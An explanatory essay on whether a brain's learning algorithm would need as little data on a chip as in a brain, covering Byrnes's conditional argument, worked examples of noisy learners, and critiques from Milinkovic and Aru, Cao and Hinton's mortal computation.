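# Do brains and silicon need the same amount of data when they run the same learning algorithm?

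## The claim and where it comes from

People learn from far less data than artificial neural networks do, including the networks that now match or beat them at many tasks. A child of about twelve has heard roughly 100 million words. The leading open large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, are trained on about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some people who forecast AI progress expect neuroscience to close this gap. They think researchers will work out how the brain learns and write the same procedure as software, which will then need about as little data as a person does. They assume that a learning algorithm needs the same amount of data whether it runs in nerve tissue or silicon.

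The figure for the child is a rounded estimate that Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, used to set the rules of a competition for language models that learn from a child-sized amount of text. They started from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, multiplied it by twelve years to get 24 to 84 million, and rounded up. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives a higher limit of a million words a month, which would be 144 million by the twelfth birthday. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard and read, and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood. These estimates differ by a factor of several, but that difference is small compared with the gap between children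 and language models.

Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for the open Chinese model of that name. DeepSeek (2026) used 32 and 33 trillion for the two models in its V4 series. The highest figure, 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, comes from a list that Samuel Knoche (2026) compiled in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dividing these figures by 100 million words gives ratios between about 150,000 and 400,000. (Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times, but they were comparing children with earlier models.) These ratios are useful mainly as orders of magnitude. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a paper on how language models relate to reading and writing, treats all such comparisons as illustrative, because web text is not speech to a child and people also see,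 touch and get answers back.

Games show a similar gap. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II after training on about 18 years of recorded human games and then about 13,300 years of play against versions of itself. A person can become competitive in well under a year. DeepMind's paper does not give the 13,300-year figure directly. Knoche calculated it from twelve training set-ups, each producing about 25,000 new steps of play a second for 44 days, at 0.369 seconds of game time per step. Split evenly, that total is about 1,100 years per set-up.

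### Terms

*Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose two learners sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and someone tests both at intervals. The numbers here are invented:

| Photographs seen | Learner A, correct | Learner B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 94% | 97% |

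To get 90 percent right, A needs 1,000 photographs and B needs 10,000, so at that level A is ten times as sample-efficient. At 95 percent the order reverses, because B gets there somewhere before 100,000 photographs and A does not. A statement about sample efficiency therefore needs a target accuracy and a rule for counting examples. B may have gone through every photograph fifty times, and under the rules that Warstadt and colleagues set for their competition, a second pass over the same text generally does not count as more text. The measure leaves out time and electricity, so a slow, expensive learner can still be very sample-efficient.

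Real learning curves differ in shape too. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model, a child's accumulated evidence for a word grows as age raised to some power. A power of 1 means that every hour of speech counts the same, and a higher power means that later hours count for more. The children's power was between 10.6 and 13.3. Frank also trained copies of GPT-2, a small, older language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their power was near 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from a handful of mentions at the zoo. Any ratio between child and machine therefore depends on the child's age. The result comes from a statistical fit, with no experimental manipulation, and a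 toddler and GPT-2 differ in nearly everything, so it doesn't show which differences are responsible.

A *learning algorithm* is the rule that turns a starting state and a stream of data into a trained model. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses, but most artificial networks use a form of gradient descent. The network makes a prediction, and the program measures the error and then shifts every parameter (an adjustable number in the network) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

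The *starting state* is everything the learner has before it receives any data. For a network, this means the layout of its connections, the initial values of its parameters, and settings such as the size of each shift. For a newborn, it means the wiring laid down during development, plus built-in rewards and aversions such as hunger and pain. How much data a learner seems to need depends on when the count begins. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours counting from the first lesson, or about sixteen years counting from birth. The AI researcher François Chollet accounted for this in his definition of intelligence, which *Reading Without a Reader* summarises as efficiency in acquiring skills relative to what the learner already had and what it has since experienced.

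The *substrate* is the physical medium that runs the algorithm, such as nerve tissue or a digital chip. Everyone agrees that the substrate affects how fast a learner runs and how much power it draws, but they disagree about whether it also affects how much data the learner needs.

### Byrnes's argument of 2021

The claim that the substrate makes little difference to how much data a learning algorithm needs entered the forecasting debate as a step in a longer argument. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. One of her methods, the "lifetime anchor", took the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood and multiplied it by a factor centred on 1,000, to allow for engineers doing worse than biology. She chose such a large factor partly because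 many existing models already needed far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. She gave the method only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast.

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, replied to her. Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, and he set out four assumptions before he began:

1. Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", and it looks like a learning algorithm, together with a procedure for using what the algorithm has learned.
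2. This algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks. Byrnes had in mind something much further away than a new network layout.
3. Humans could understand the algorithm, though nobody does yet. He explained in the comments that the opposite would be a "nightmarishly-complicated" contraption that engineers could find only through automated search.
4. People will eventually figure the algorithm out and get transformative AI from it.

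If all four hold, Cotra's point about data is much weaker, because the data-hungry models she was considering were deep networks, and the brain is assumed to do something else. Byrnes wrote that an algorithm like the brain's would presumably be about as sample-efficient as the brain itself, "for obvious reasons". He also made the more general claim that "the sample efficiency of brains and silicon should be similar", meaning that similar learning algorithms, run on similar data, should produce similarly capable models. From this he argued that training such a system might be cheap.

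Byrnes wrote at the top of the post that he didn't "exactly believe" the assumptions, and he offered no evidence for or against them. When a commenter objected that the whole argument depended on the assumptions, Byrnes answered that he was arguing only "IF assumptions THEN conclusion" and had given no reason to think the assumptions likely. He also acknowledged that Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected them. So it would be wrong to cite the post as a prediction that brain-like AI will learn from the amount of data a child gets.

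Even as a conditional, the claim has a gap, because none of the four assumptions is about the substrate. The first comes closest, since it attributes human intelligence to an algorithm, and people ordinarily think different machines can run the same algorithm. But equal sample efficiency also requires that a chip can run this particular algorithm without changing it in ways that matter for learning, and that engineers can supply a starting state about as good as a baby's. Byrnes's "obvious reasons" cover both of these further assumptions, but he did not spell those reasons out.

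### The strict claim, the loose claim and a separate question

Byrnes's sentence can be read as making either of two claims. The *strict claim* is that an identical algorithm with an identical starting state and identical data learns equally fast on any substrate, measured in data rather than hours. This is close to true by definition. If two machines make the same change to the same numbers after each datum, they hold the same model after the thousandth datum, whatever they are made of. But one can reasonably doubt whether the strict claim ever applies to a brain and a chip.

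The *loose claim* is that similar algorithms on similar data give similarly capable models, whatever the substrate. Byrnes wrote this version, and forecasts depend on it because no engineer is going to reproduce a brain's learning exactly. It could be false, because two algorithms can look alike on paper but differ in a setting that determines whether they learn at all. Nobody has a measure of how similar two algorithms must be for the claim to hold.

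Whether the data are similar is also a judgement call. Byrnes expected future programmers to train a brain-like system on videos, books and virtual environments, then add comparatively little handling of real objects at the end, which may or may not count as similar to a childhood. Matching the number of words would not settle the question. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of language models trained on transcripts of individual children's recordings, found substantial differences between one child's data and another's. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) also cautions that the gap between children and machines is not only a matter of word counts. Byrnes's sentence also leaves out the starting state. He may have counted it as part of the algorithm, but if it is treated separately, the loose claim must also require a similar starting state.

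People often confuse both claims with the question of whether today's networks are as sample-efficient as people. The numbers at the head of this section bear on that question but don't test either claim, because AlphaStar and a StarCraft player differ in algorithm, starting state and data as well as in substrate. The view that current networks learn very inefficiently is compatible with the view that silicon is no handicap, and Byrnes seems to hold both. In a 2026 comment under Knoche's post, he wrote that the brain has "much higher sample efficiency than existing DNN [deep neural network] algorithms". He granted that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with a self-driving car company's record, because the teenager arrives with years of other experience. But he argued that no general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years on videos,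 books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in thirty hours.

Patel also thinks that today's networks are far less efficient than people, and he doubts that making them larger would close the gap. Knoche thinks that most of the gap disappears once the comparison is fair, and he points out that the raw gap settles little about the future. Byrnes thinks that current algorithms are missing something fundamental, and guesses that human-level AI will eventually need only "one consumer gaming GPU", a single graphics chip, even for training. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that something fundamental is missing but concludes that human-level AI is not close at all.

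Nobody knows what the brain's learning algorithm is, so nobody has run it on a chip, and all the evidence on the strict and loose claims is indirect. There are three main views. The first is that only the algorithm, the starting state and the data matter, so a good enough copy of the brain's learning would need about as much data on silicon as it does in a head. The second is that the physical properties of nerve tissue are part of how brains learn, so moving the algorithm to a chip changes it and may change how much data it needs. The third, Knoche's, is that the gap in how much data brains and networks need comes mostly from unequal comparisons, such as comparing a person who has years of experience with a network that starts from random numbers. His view is compatible with either of the others because it concerns how much of a gap there is to explain.

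## The case that only the algorithm and the data matter

On the view that silicon is no handicap, a learning algorithm is a mathematical function, so the same inputs always give the same output. The inputs are the starting state s, the first n examples Dₙ and, if the algorithm uses chance, some random draws r. If the algorithm is A, the trained model is A(s, Dₙ, r), and the number of examples the learner needs is the smallest n at which this model reaches the target accuracy. That number does not depend on the device, so any two devices that compute A from the same inputs have the same learning curve, even if one takes a microsecond per example and the other a week.

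This reasoning is much older than AI forecasting. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a digital computer as a machine that can do whatever a human clerk could do with a book of fixed rules and unlimited paper. He argued that, "considerations of speed apart", one such machine can do the work of any other if it has a suitable program. Brains and computers both use electricity, but Turing thought this similarity was superficial because Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical computer in the nineteenth century.

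Learning programs also give the same results on different hardware. In 1961 Donald Michie, who had no computer available, built a machine that learned noughts and crosses out of 304 matchboxes, one for each layout of the board. Each box held coloured beads that stood for possible moves, and a bead drawn at random decided the move. Michie removed beads after a loss and added some after a win. Software that follows this procedure, with the same opponents and the same random draws, produces the same player after the same number of games.

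### A learner with one weight

The smallest useful example has a single adjustable number, w, which starts at 0 and should end at 1. After each example the learner applies the rule

w ← w + η(target − w)

where η, the step size, is the fraction of the remaining error that one update removes. With η = 0.5, w goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the error is 1, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. After n examples it is (1 − η)ⁿ, and it falls below 1 percent of its starting size at the seventh example. That is true for a person with a pencil and for a chip, and it would be true for a cell whose chemistry moved some quantity halfway to its target each time.

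Something like this rule appears in both brains and software. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a paper on what neuroscience and AI have taken from each other, recounts how Schultz discovered that dopamine neurons in the midbrain encode reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal gets and what it expected. Sutton and Barto had independently worked out the same signal for temporal difference learning, a method for training software by reward. The method's target is the reward just received plus the learner's own forecast of the rewards still to come. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find the brain's algorithm, but a shared error signal doesn't establish a shared algorithm, because it leaves open how the brain uses the error to change an enormous number of synapses.

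### What noise does to the learning curve

Nerve tissue isn't exact, and noise is the clearest way for a physical medium to enter the sum. Suppose every update misses by a random amount that averages zero, has standard deviation σ and is independent of earlier misses. The error e then follows

new e = (1 − η) × old e + noise

Now square both sides and take the average over many runs. The cross term drops out because the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the old error. Writing v for the mean squared error, this leaves

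new v = (1 − η)² × old v + σ²

The error stops improving when an update leaves v unchanged. Since 1 − (1 − η)² = η(2 − η), this happens at v = σ²/(η(2 − η)), provided η is between 0 and 2. With η = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, v is about 0.0133. Its square root, about 0.115, is the typical error that remains however long learning continues.

| Examples | Error without noise | Typical error with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
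| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.131 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.120 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.115 |

The noisy learner needs four examples to get the error down to 0.15, and the exact learner needs three. At 0.10, the exact learner still needs only four, but the noisy one never reaches it. So the medium can greatly affect how much data a learner needs if the target is close to the lowest error the noisy learner can reach. But a chip that adds random numbers with the same σ reproduces the right-hand column, and one that adds none reproduces the middle column, so in this example moving from tissue to silicon requires no extra data.

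The floor falls as η rises towards 1, because a bigger step corrects more of the noise left by earlier updates. Noise in the examples has the opposite effect. If the target is reported with a random error of standard deviation τ, each update includes only η times that error, and the floor becomes ητ²/(2 − η), which shrinks as the steps get smaller. A learner with both kinds of noise needs a compromise. With τ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the floor is lowest at a step size of about 0.095, but on an exact chip, which has no update noise, even smaller steps would give a lower error in the long run. An engineer who copied a brain's step sizes onto a chip might therefore be correcting for noise that the chip doesn't have. The chip would do no worse than the brain, but retuning the step sizes might improve it.

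Raman and O'Leary (2018), in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, did the corresponding analysis for networks with many weights. They gave each synapse independent noise, so the total variance grows with the number of synapses. In their simulations, a "student" network learned to reproduce the output of a fixed "teacher" network, and they varied the student's size by adding neurons and connections that the task didn't require. When the synapses were free of noise, bigger students learned faster and reached higher accuracy. With a little noise in every synapse, increasing the student's size improved both learning speed and final accuracy up to a point, then worsened them.

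Raman and O'Leary point out that the connections in artificial networks don't have the unavoidable noise of biological synapses. If noise were the only difference, a chip should need no more data than tissue, and it could also make use of a larger network. The main reservation is that they treat synaptic noise as unrelated to learning. If the brain uses its noise, for example to try out alternatives, then a noiseless copy is running a different algorithm.

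### The four premises

The one-weight case is easy because a few lines contain everything there is to know about the learner. To say the same of a brain, one needs four premises:

1. A computer can calculate what the brain does when it learns.
2. The copy includes all the state that affects learning.
3. Either learning tolerates the difference in noise, or engineers copy the noise.
4. The learner's actions bring it the same data.

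Turing considered an objection to the premise about calculation, which is that the nervous system doesn't jump between clearly separate states as a digital computer does. A small error in the information about one nerve impulse's size may make a large difference to the size of the next. He agreed, but gave the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that used continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer to a problem, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for π, it could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, picking 3.14 about 55 percent of the time. Turing was discussing whether a questioner could tell the two machines apart, not how much data they need, but his reply also applies to learning. A chip wouldn't reproduce a particular brain's exact learning curve, but it could reproduce the range of curves that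 such a brain might have had. For noisy learners, the strict claim is therefore about averages over many runs.

The premise about state is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a learner's state can include more than its current estimate, w. For example, a learner that estimates an average uses a step size of 1 for the first example, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. If someone copies w to a new machine after a hundred examples but doesn't copy the example counter, the counter restarts at 1. The next example then overwrites w completely, and the learner loses what it learned from the first hundred, even though w was copied correctly and the learning rule is the same. In a brain, the equivalent of the counter could be a chemical trace of how recently a synapse changed, or the age at which some region becomes less flexible.

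How much state a newborn's brain contains is an open question. Turing guessed that it is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that this would make it easy to program. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay on how the brain trains itself, suggests that the brain starts with more. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution has built in many highly specific cost functions (scores that a learner tries to improve), which train different parts of the cortex. The essay also presents Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns during the animal's lifetime, and a steering subsystem. An engineer who copied the learning subsystem perfectly but guessed at the steering subsystem would have the right algorithm and the wrong starting state. The resulting system might need more data than a child, or might learn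 different things from the same data.

A learner's actions also affect what data it gets. A child looks at some things, ignores others and asks questions. A commenter under Knoche's post pointed out that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas language models do most of their initial training on data that their own behaviour did not produce. Two copies of one noisy learner can therefore have had different data by the end of a year, if one happens to crawl towards the dog and the other towards the piano. The argument can accommodate this if "the same data" is taken to mean "the same body in the same surroundings" and the comparison is again made over many runs.

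But it does bring speed back in. Turing could set speed aside, and for a learner that reads from a file this is harmless. A simulated driver that takes a minute to compute one second of thought will hit a wall, and will learn from different data than a driver who steered round it. (A virtual world that slows down to match would fix this.)

### Marr's levels and simulated neurons

The neuroscientist David Marr introduced the standard distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs it. A cash register and a schoolchild both compute sums, perhaps with the same algorithm of adding digits and carrying, but on different hardware. In the one-weight example, the task is to find the target, the algorithm is to halve the error each time, and the hardware is a pencil, a chip or a cell.

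The procedure determines how much data the learner needs. Knowing the task isn't enough, because a learner with η = 1 finishes the same task in one example, although with noisy examples it would keep copying the latest one. Once the whole procedure is known, including any noise, knowing the hardware adds nothing. In Marr's terms, defenders of the strict claim assume that the brain's procedure can be separated from its hardware. They can still study the hardware closely, since it is some of the best evidence about what the procedure is.

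It may be possible to run the algorithm without understanding it. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes compared two ways of putting a brain-like algorithm on a chip. Engineers could work out how the algorithm operates and write it as ordinary software, or they could simulate the neurons and let the simulation run it. He wrote that the simulation would have an inefficiency factor of 1 "by definition". He was referring to the amount of computation, but the reasoning also applies to data. If a simulation makes every change that the real neurons would have made, it learns what they would have learned from each example. This is true "by definition" because the premise about state rules out any simulation that omits something relevant to learning.

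Byrnes expected engineers to write the algorithm directly, because simulating neurons wastes a lot of computation. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to get the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. His other example was a circuit of about 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around a loop. A programmer could replace the circuit with one line, y = sin(ωt + φ).

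When the question is how much data a system needs, though, replacing the 30 neurons with a sine formula is safe only if the circuit contributes nothing but the wave. If those neurons also adjust their connections with experience, the formula leaves out part of the learning. A full simulation would take a lot of computation but would preserve details that nobody knew were important. The short program takes much less, but the programmer has to know which details can be left out. The argument from simulation therefore makes it plausible that some program on a chip could match a brain's data needs, but it gives much weaker reason to expect this of the programs that engineers would want to run.

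### Is the strict claim a tautology?

One might object that the strict claim predicts nothing, because no result could count against it. If a copy on a chip learns more slowly than the brain did, a defender can always answer that the algorithm wasn't quite the same or that the copy left something out.

This objection is correct about the bare claim, but the claim is still useful because it moves the dispute to finding the algorithm. Someone might think that brains learn quickly because of the way hormones spread through tissue. If a program can represent that effect, the effect is part of the algorithm, and the job is to find out what it does. If no program can, the critic needs to explain which step can't be calculated. Either way, the discussion is about a particular mechanism that people can study, which is better than arguing about silicon in general.

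The weakness of this reply is that a defender can rescue the claim from any objection by adding more to the state, if necessary down to the position of every molecule. "The algorithm" is then a complete physical description of one brain, which keeps the strict claim true but makes it useless to engineers. Forecasters need a claim that could turn out to be wrong, namely that some description well above the level of molecules, perhaps connection strengths and firing patterns plus a list of chemical signals, is enough to work out how the brain will learn next, with everything finer treated as noise. One can imagine testing this on a small scale by checking whether two pieces of tissue that match on such a description, but differ in finer detail, learn alike.

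The view that only the algorithm and the data matter has some indirect support. Raman and O'Leary note that synapses fluctuate continuously because their receptors and signalling components turn over. Animals keep learning anyway, so learning can't depend on exactly which molecules are in place. But tolerating small fluctuations in working machinery doesn't imply that learning would tolerate having all of that machinery replaced by arithmetic.

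In the comments under *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes described a view that he thinks is common among neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, who would reject any short description of intelligence. They see intelligence as a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly elaborate contraption with many interrelated state variables, which crashes if any of its steps undergoes a major change. Byrnes strongly disagrees. If this view is right, the strict claim would still be technically true, but it would be of almost no help to people trying to build anything.

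### What the loose claim needs in addition

The argument from functions doesn't establish the loose claim, which forecasts depend on. Identical functions give identical outputs from identical inputs, but this doesn't imply anything about functions that are only similar. The loose claim also requires the premise that small differences in the algorithm make only small differences in the result.

A learner with one weight shows how this premise can hold and then fail. Raising η from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the number of examples needed to get below 1 percent error from seven to six. At η = 1.9, every update overshoots the target, so the error flips sign and shrinks by only a tenth each time, and the learner needs 44 examples. At η = 2.1, the overshoot is large enough that the error grows by a tenth each time, and after 44 examples it is about 66 times its starting size. Yet the change from 1.9 to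 2.1 is proportionally smaller than the change from 0.5 to 0.6. Whether a rough copy of the brain's algorithm would work therefore depends on how close the brain's settings are to a threshold like this, which nobody knows.

It is also unclear what counts as a small difference. Someone might call the two algorithms similar because dopamine neurons and language models both involve learning from prediction errors. Byrnes, commenting under Knoche's post, sees large differences between brains and even an enormous language model. Brains learn continually, plan with a model of the world, and have small cortical circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. Without a measure of similarity, it would be easy to decide afterwards whether a copy had been similar based on whether it worked.

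Human variation gives the premise some support, since people's brains differ in size, wiring and chemistry, yet nearly all of them learn to talk. Learning also seems to tolerate big differences in data. Byrnes points out that people who are blind from birth, or deafblind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant, although he thinks more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching a sighted person's brain is visual. Turing had made a similar point about educating a machine without eyes, using Helen Keller as his example. But all these brains share one evolved design, and evolution has had a long time to remove the variants that couldn't learn. An engineer's mistakes would be of other kinds and wouldn't have gone through that selection. Experiments that add noise to artificial networks or reduce their numerical precision test the premise more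 directly, as do training recipes that change how much data a network needs.

Engineers might also depart from the brain's algorithm on purpose. On a chip, they can run ten copies of a learner on different experiences and then merge them, which no animal can do. In the one-weight case with exact examples, this wastes data. Ten copies that each take one example all arrive at 0.5, so the merged learner has an error of 0.5 after ten examples, while a single learner taking the ten one after another would have an error of about 0.001. Merging helps somewhat when the examples are noisy, because averaging ten copies cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth.

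Byrnes's post assumed, as the most cautious case, that a brain-like learner can't combine parallel experiences at all. A commenter objected that animals provide no evidence either way, since they could never have split and merged even if their algorithms allowed it. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful but said he didn't know how much time it would save, since some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra.

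The argument might need only a weaker premise, that some version close to the brain's algorithm learns well on a chip and that engineers can tell from partial successes what to change next. They could then find a good version by adjusting the first copy, even if that copy doesn't work. Turing wrote that nobody should expect to find a good "child machine" at the first attempt, and that an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared the process to evolution but hoped it would be quicker, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it.

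The brain's record becomes a weaker guide to the outcome, though, as the search for an algorithm moves further from the brain's. Byrnes conceded this for the extreme case, in which only automated search can find a working algorithm. He wrote that the result might then be "wildly different" from the brain's algorithm, and that its computational requirements would be more uncertain. Its data requirements would be more uncertain too.

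## The case that the physical medium changes learning

Some researchers doubt that a chip could run the brain's learning algorithm unchanged. One argument is that nobody can separate the algorithm from the tissue that runs it. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, argues instead that each medium favours its own way of learning, so brains and chips tend to learn differently. A third argument is based on how much a single neuron does compared with one unit of an artificial network.

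### Separating the procedure from the tissue

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their position biological computationalism. They summarise it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) with the phrase "the algorithm is the substrate". They think the brain's way of computing has three properties that conventional computers lack:

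- It is hybrid. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, and each process keeps altering the other.
- Its scales are inseparable. Activity in ion channels (pores in a neuron's membrane), branches of neurons, circuits and the whole brain affects activity at every other scale, so a change to the "implementation" also changes the computation.
- Energy limits shape it. In their view, a tight energy budget affects what the brain can represent, how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

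On an ordinary computer, a fixed list of instructions acts as a layer between the program and the circuits. Any chip that supports the list can run the program, whatever its transistors are like. Milinkovic and Aru's *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* presents evidence that brains have no such layer. For example, some neurons never fire and instead pass on a graded voltage. Research from the 1990s found that these graded signals can carry more information per second than trains of spikes. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input, can also detect the order in which signals arrive, so a neuron's response depends on more than its latest input.

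Most of this argument concerns consciousness. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* says the theory is about computations "capable of supporting consciousness", and the experiments in the talk compare wakefulness with sleep, anaesthesia and the effects of a psychedelic. The theory's explicit claim about learning is that energy limits shape it, which could be true even if a chip can copy the result. The theory doesn't predict how many more examples a digital copy would need. Milinkovic and Aru also allow that digital systems may become more capable, and that a non-biological machine might have the right organisation. Milinkovic calls their conditions "at best necessary" for consciousness.

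Such a prediction would require showing that a program can't calculate some step in the brain's learning. The continuity of voltages doesn't show this, because noise limits how much information a voltage can carry. If the signal in a voltage has 100 times the variance of the noise, and the noise is normally distributed, then by Claude Shannon's formula one reading can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 100), or about 3.3 bits. Chips commonly store a number in 16 bits, so rounding would lose very little. Where tiny differences grow, Turing's reply about the nervous system applies, because the tissue wouldn't repeat itself exactly either.

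The MIT Press Reader's *Is Life a Form of Computation?* gives similar replies about randomness and parallel activity. Computers can generate numbers that look random, and modern AI training already relies on both randomness and parallel processing. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a blog post about the theory, relays the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why consciousness should depend on the medium in this way when motor control and many other bodily functions don't. The same question applies to learning, although learning may not resemble motor control in this respect.

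Another reason to think the learning procedure is inseparable from its physical medium is that a neuron's behaviour depends partly on its past energy use as well as its current inputs. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, gives the example of adenosine outside cells, which affects neural firing over relatively long periods. The paper contrasts this with standard hardware, where the program and its input determine the computer's state regardless of the machine's physical history.

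But this is only more state for a copy to include, like the example counter in the learner that estimates an average. If adenosine matters, a programmer can add a variable a, update it with a rule such as a ← 0.9a + activity, and make the simulated neuron harder to excite when a is high. (The 0.9 is invented; someone would have to measure the real value.) *From Maps to Metabolism* also cites recent work on learning in *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism with no synapses. Copying only connection strengths would therefore capture none of what it had learned.

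*Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026), a paper about sleep, argues that the brain consumes its own structure as it computes. It compares brains with old analog computers, which represented numbers as voltages or movements and needed frequent calibration because their components drifted. If the comparison is right, some of the brain's machinery exists to undo wear that a digital copy wouldn't have.

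### Cao's argument about function

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a memory or a pain is the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Many functionalists infer that very different physical systems could have the same mental states, an idea called multiple realizability. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) accepts the functionalist starting point but doubts this inference. She thinks the brain's functions demand so much of the material that performs them that few other materials would work.

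Cao challenges a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and the patient keeps talking normally. She asks what those inputs and outputs would have to include. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, which diffuses through tissue instead of following the wiring. Cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses. Molecules involved in supplying energy also act as signals. A replacement chip would have to handle all of this while working with the living cells around it.

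A chip that replaced a neuron would also have to change as the neuron does. Cao counts a neuron's internal changes among its outputs because they affect how it will respond later. A chip that reproduced the neuron's current spikes but didn't adjust its connections would soon become a poor replacement. She grants that someone interested only in a few hundred milliseconds of activity might ignore such changes, but says they play a larger role in learning and memory. Here she sets consciousness aside and asks only whether another system could have the brain's functional organisation. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites her work to support the conclusion that transplanted brain computations wouldn't produce a similar kind of mind or behaviour.

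The obvious reply is that a simulation of the whole brain avoids the problem of fitting in with living cells. A silicon neuron in a real brain has to release real nitric oxide, but in a simulation the gas can be a number that one simulated cell passes to its neighbours. And sample efficiency depends only on the learner's test results. Cao notes that it doesn't matter whether a chess machine displays its move, speaks it or pushes the piece, because people can translate, but she adds that this doesn't make the process behind the move independent of its medium. That is a fair point about minds, but it doesn't affect the count of how many games the machine needed before it played well.

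Cao's better answer is that a simulation that is possible in theory may be impossible with the time and space available. Simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. How much this matters depends on whether the simulation has to include proteins. If one number per synapse for the local nitric oxide level is enough, the extra computation is modest, but if learning depends on individual molecules, the project is hopeless. Cao mainly doubts that we can copy the whole range of what a brain does in ordinary life. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about copying very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and notes that such attempts have had striking successes. Copying how people learn to recognise faces could therefore work even if we can't copy everything a child learns while growing up.

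*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which argues for AI systems with more varied parts, makes a similar point. It accepts that silicon may realise cognition if it preserves the relevant causal organisation, but points out that this doesn't make every network layout efficient or reliable, so engineers still have to find one that works.

### Mortal computation

Hinton argues that how well an algorithm works depends on the kind of machine running it. He doesn't claim that a chip can't run the brain's algorithm. Marr had also said in passing, in a remark Cao quotes, that "some styles of algorithm will suit some physical substrates better than others". Marr's example was wiring. A conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, whereas a brain has around 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells, so a computer often does better by carrying out operations one after another.

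Hinton proposed "mortal computation" at a machine-learning conference in late 2022, as TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022) reported. Manufacturers normally make digital chips precise enough to run the same model identically. The model is "immortal" because its weights can outlive any particular machine. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains that making chips behave identically takes a lot of energy and precise fabrication. Engineers could instead build low-power analog machines whose components all differ slightly. Each machine would learn to use the peculiarities of its own components, so its weights would be of little use on any other machine.

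Suppose a machine has one learned weight, w, and its output is g × w, where g is a property of the machine's hardware that nobody has measured. If the output should be 1, a machine with g = 0.8 learns w = 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Copying that weight to a machine with g = 1.2 gives an output of 1.5. The second machine needs a weight of about 0.83, and it has to learn that weight because its g is unknown.

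The component also affects how much data the machine needs. Let both machines start at w = 0 and add η × error to w after each example, where the error is 1 − gw. The new error is then

1 − g(w + η × error) = (1 − ηg) × error

With η = 0.5, each example leaves 60 percent of the error on the g = 0.8 machine and 40 percent on the g = 1.2 machine, so the first needs ten examples to bring the error below 1 percent of its starting value and the second needs six. Both machines start with the same weight, see the same data and follow the same written rule. A digital program that multiplies by 0.8 in the same place also needs ten examples. The strict claim still holds if g counts as part of the learner's starting state, but someone who looks only at the written rule would conclude that the medium changes sample efficiency.

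A mortal machine can pass its knowledge to another machine only by teaching it. The second machine learns to imitate the first one's outputs, which Hinton describes as "a slow and painful process". Identical digital models can instead pool what they learn directly.

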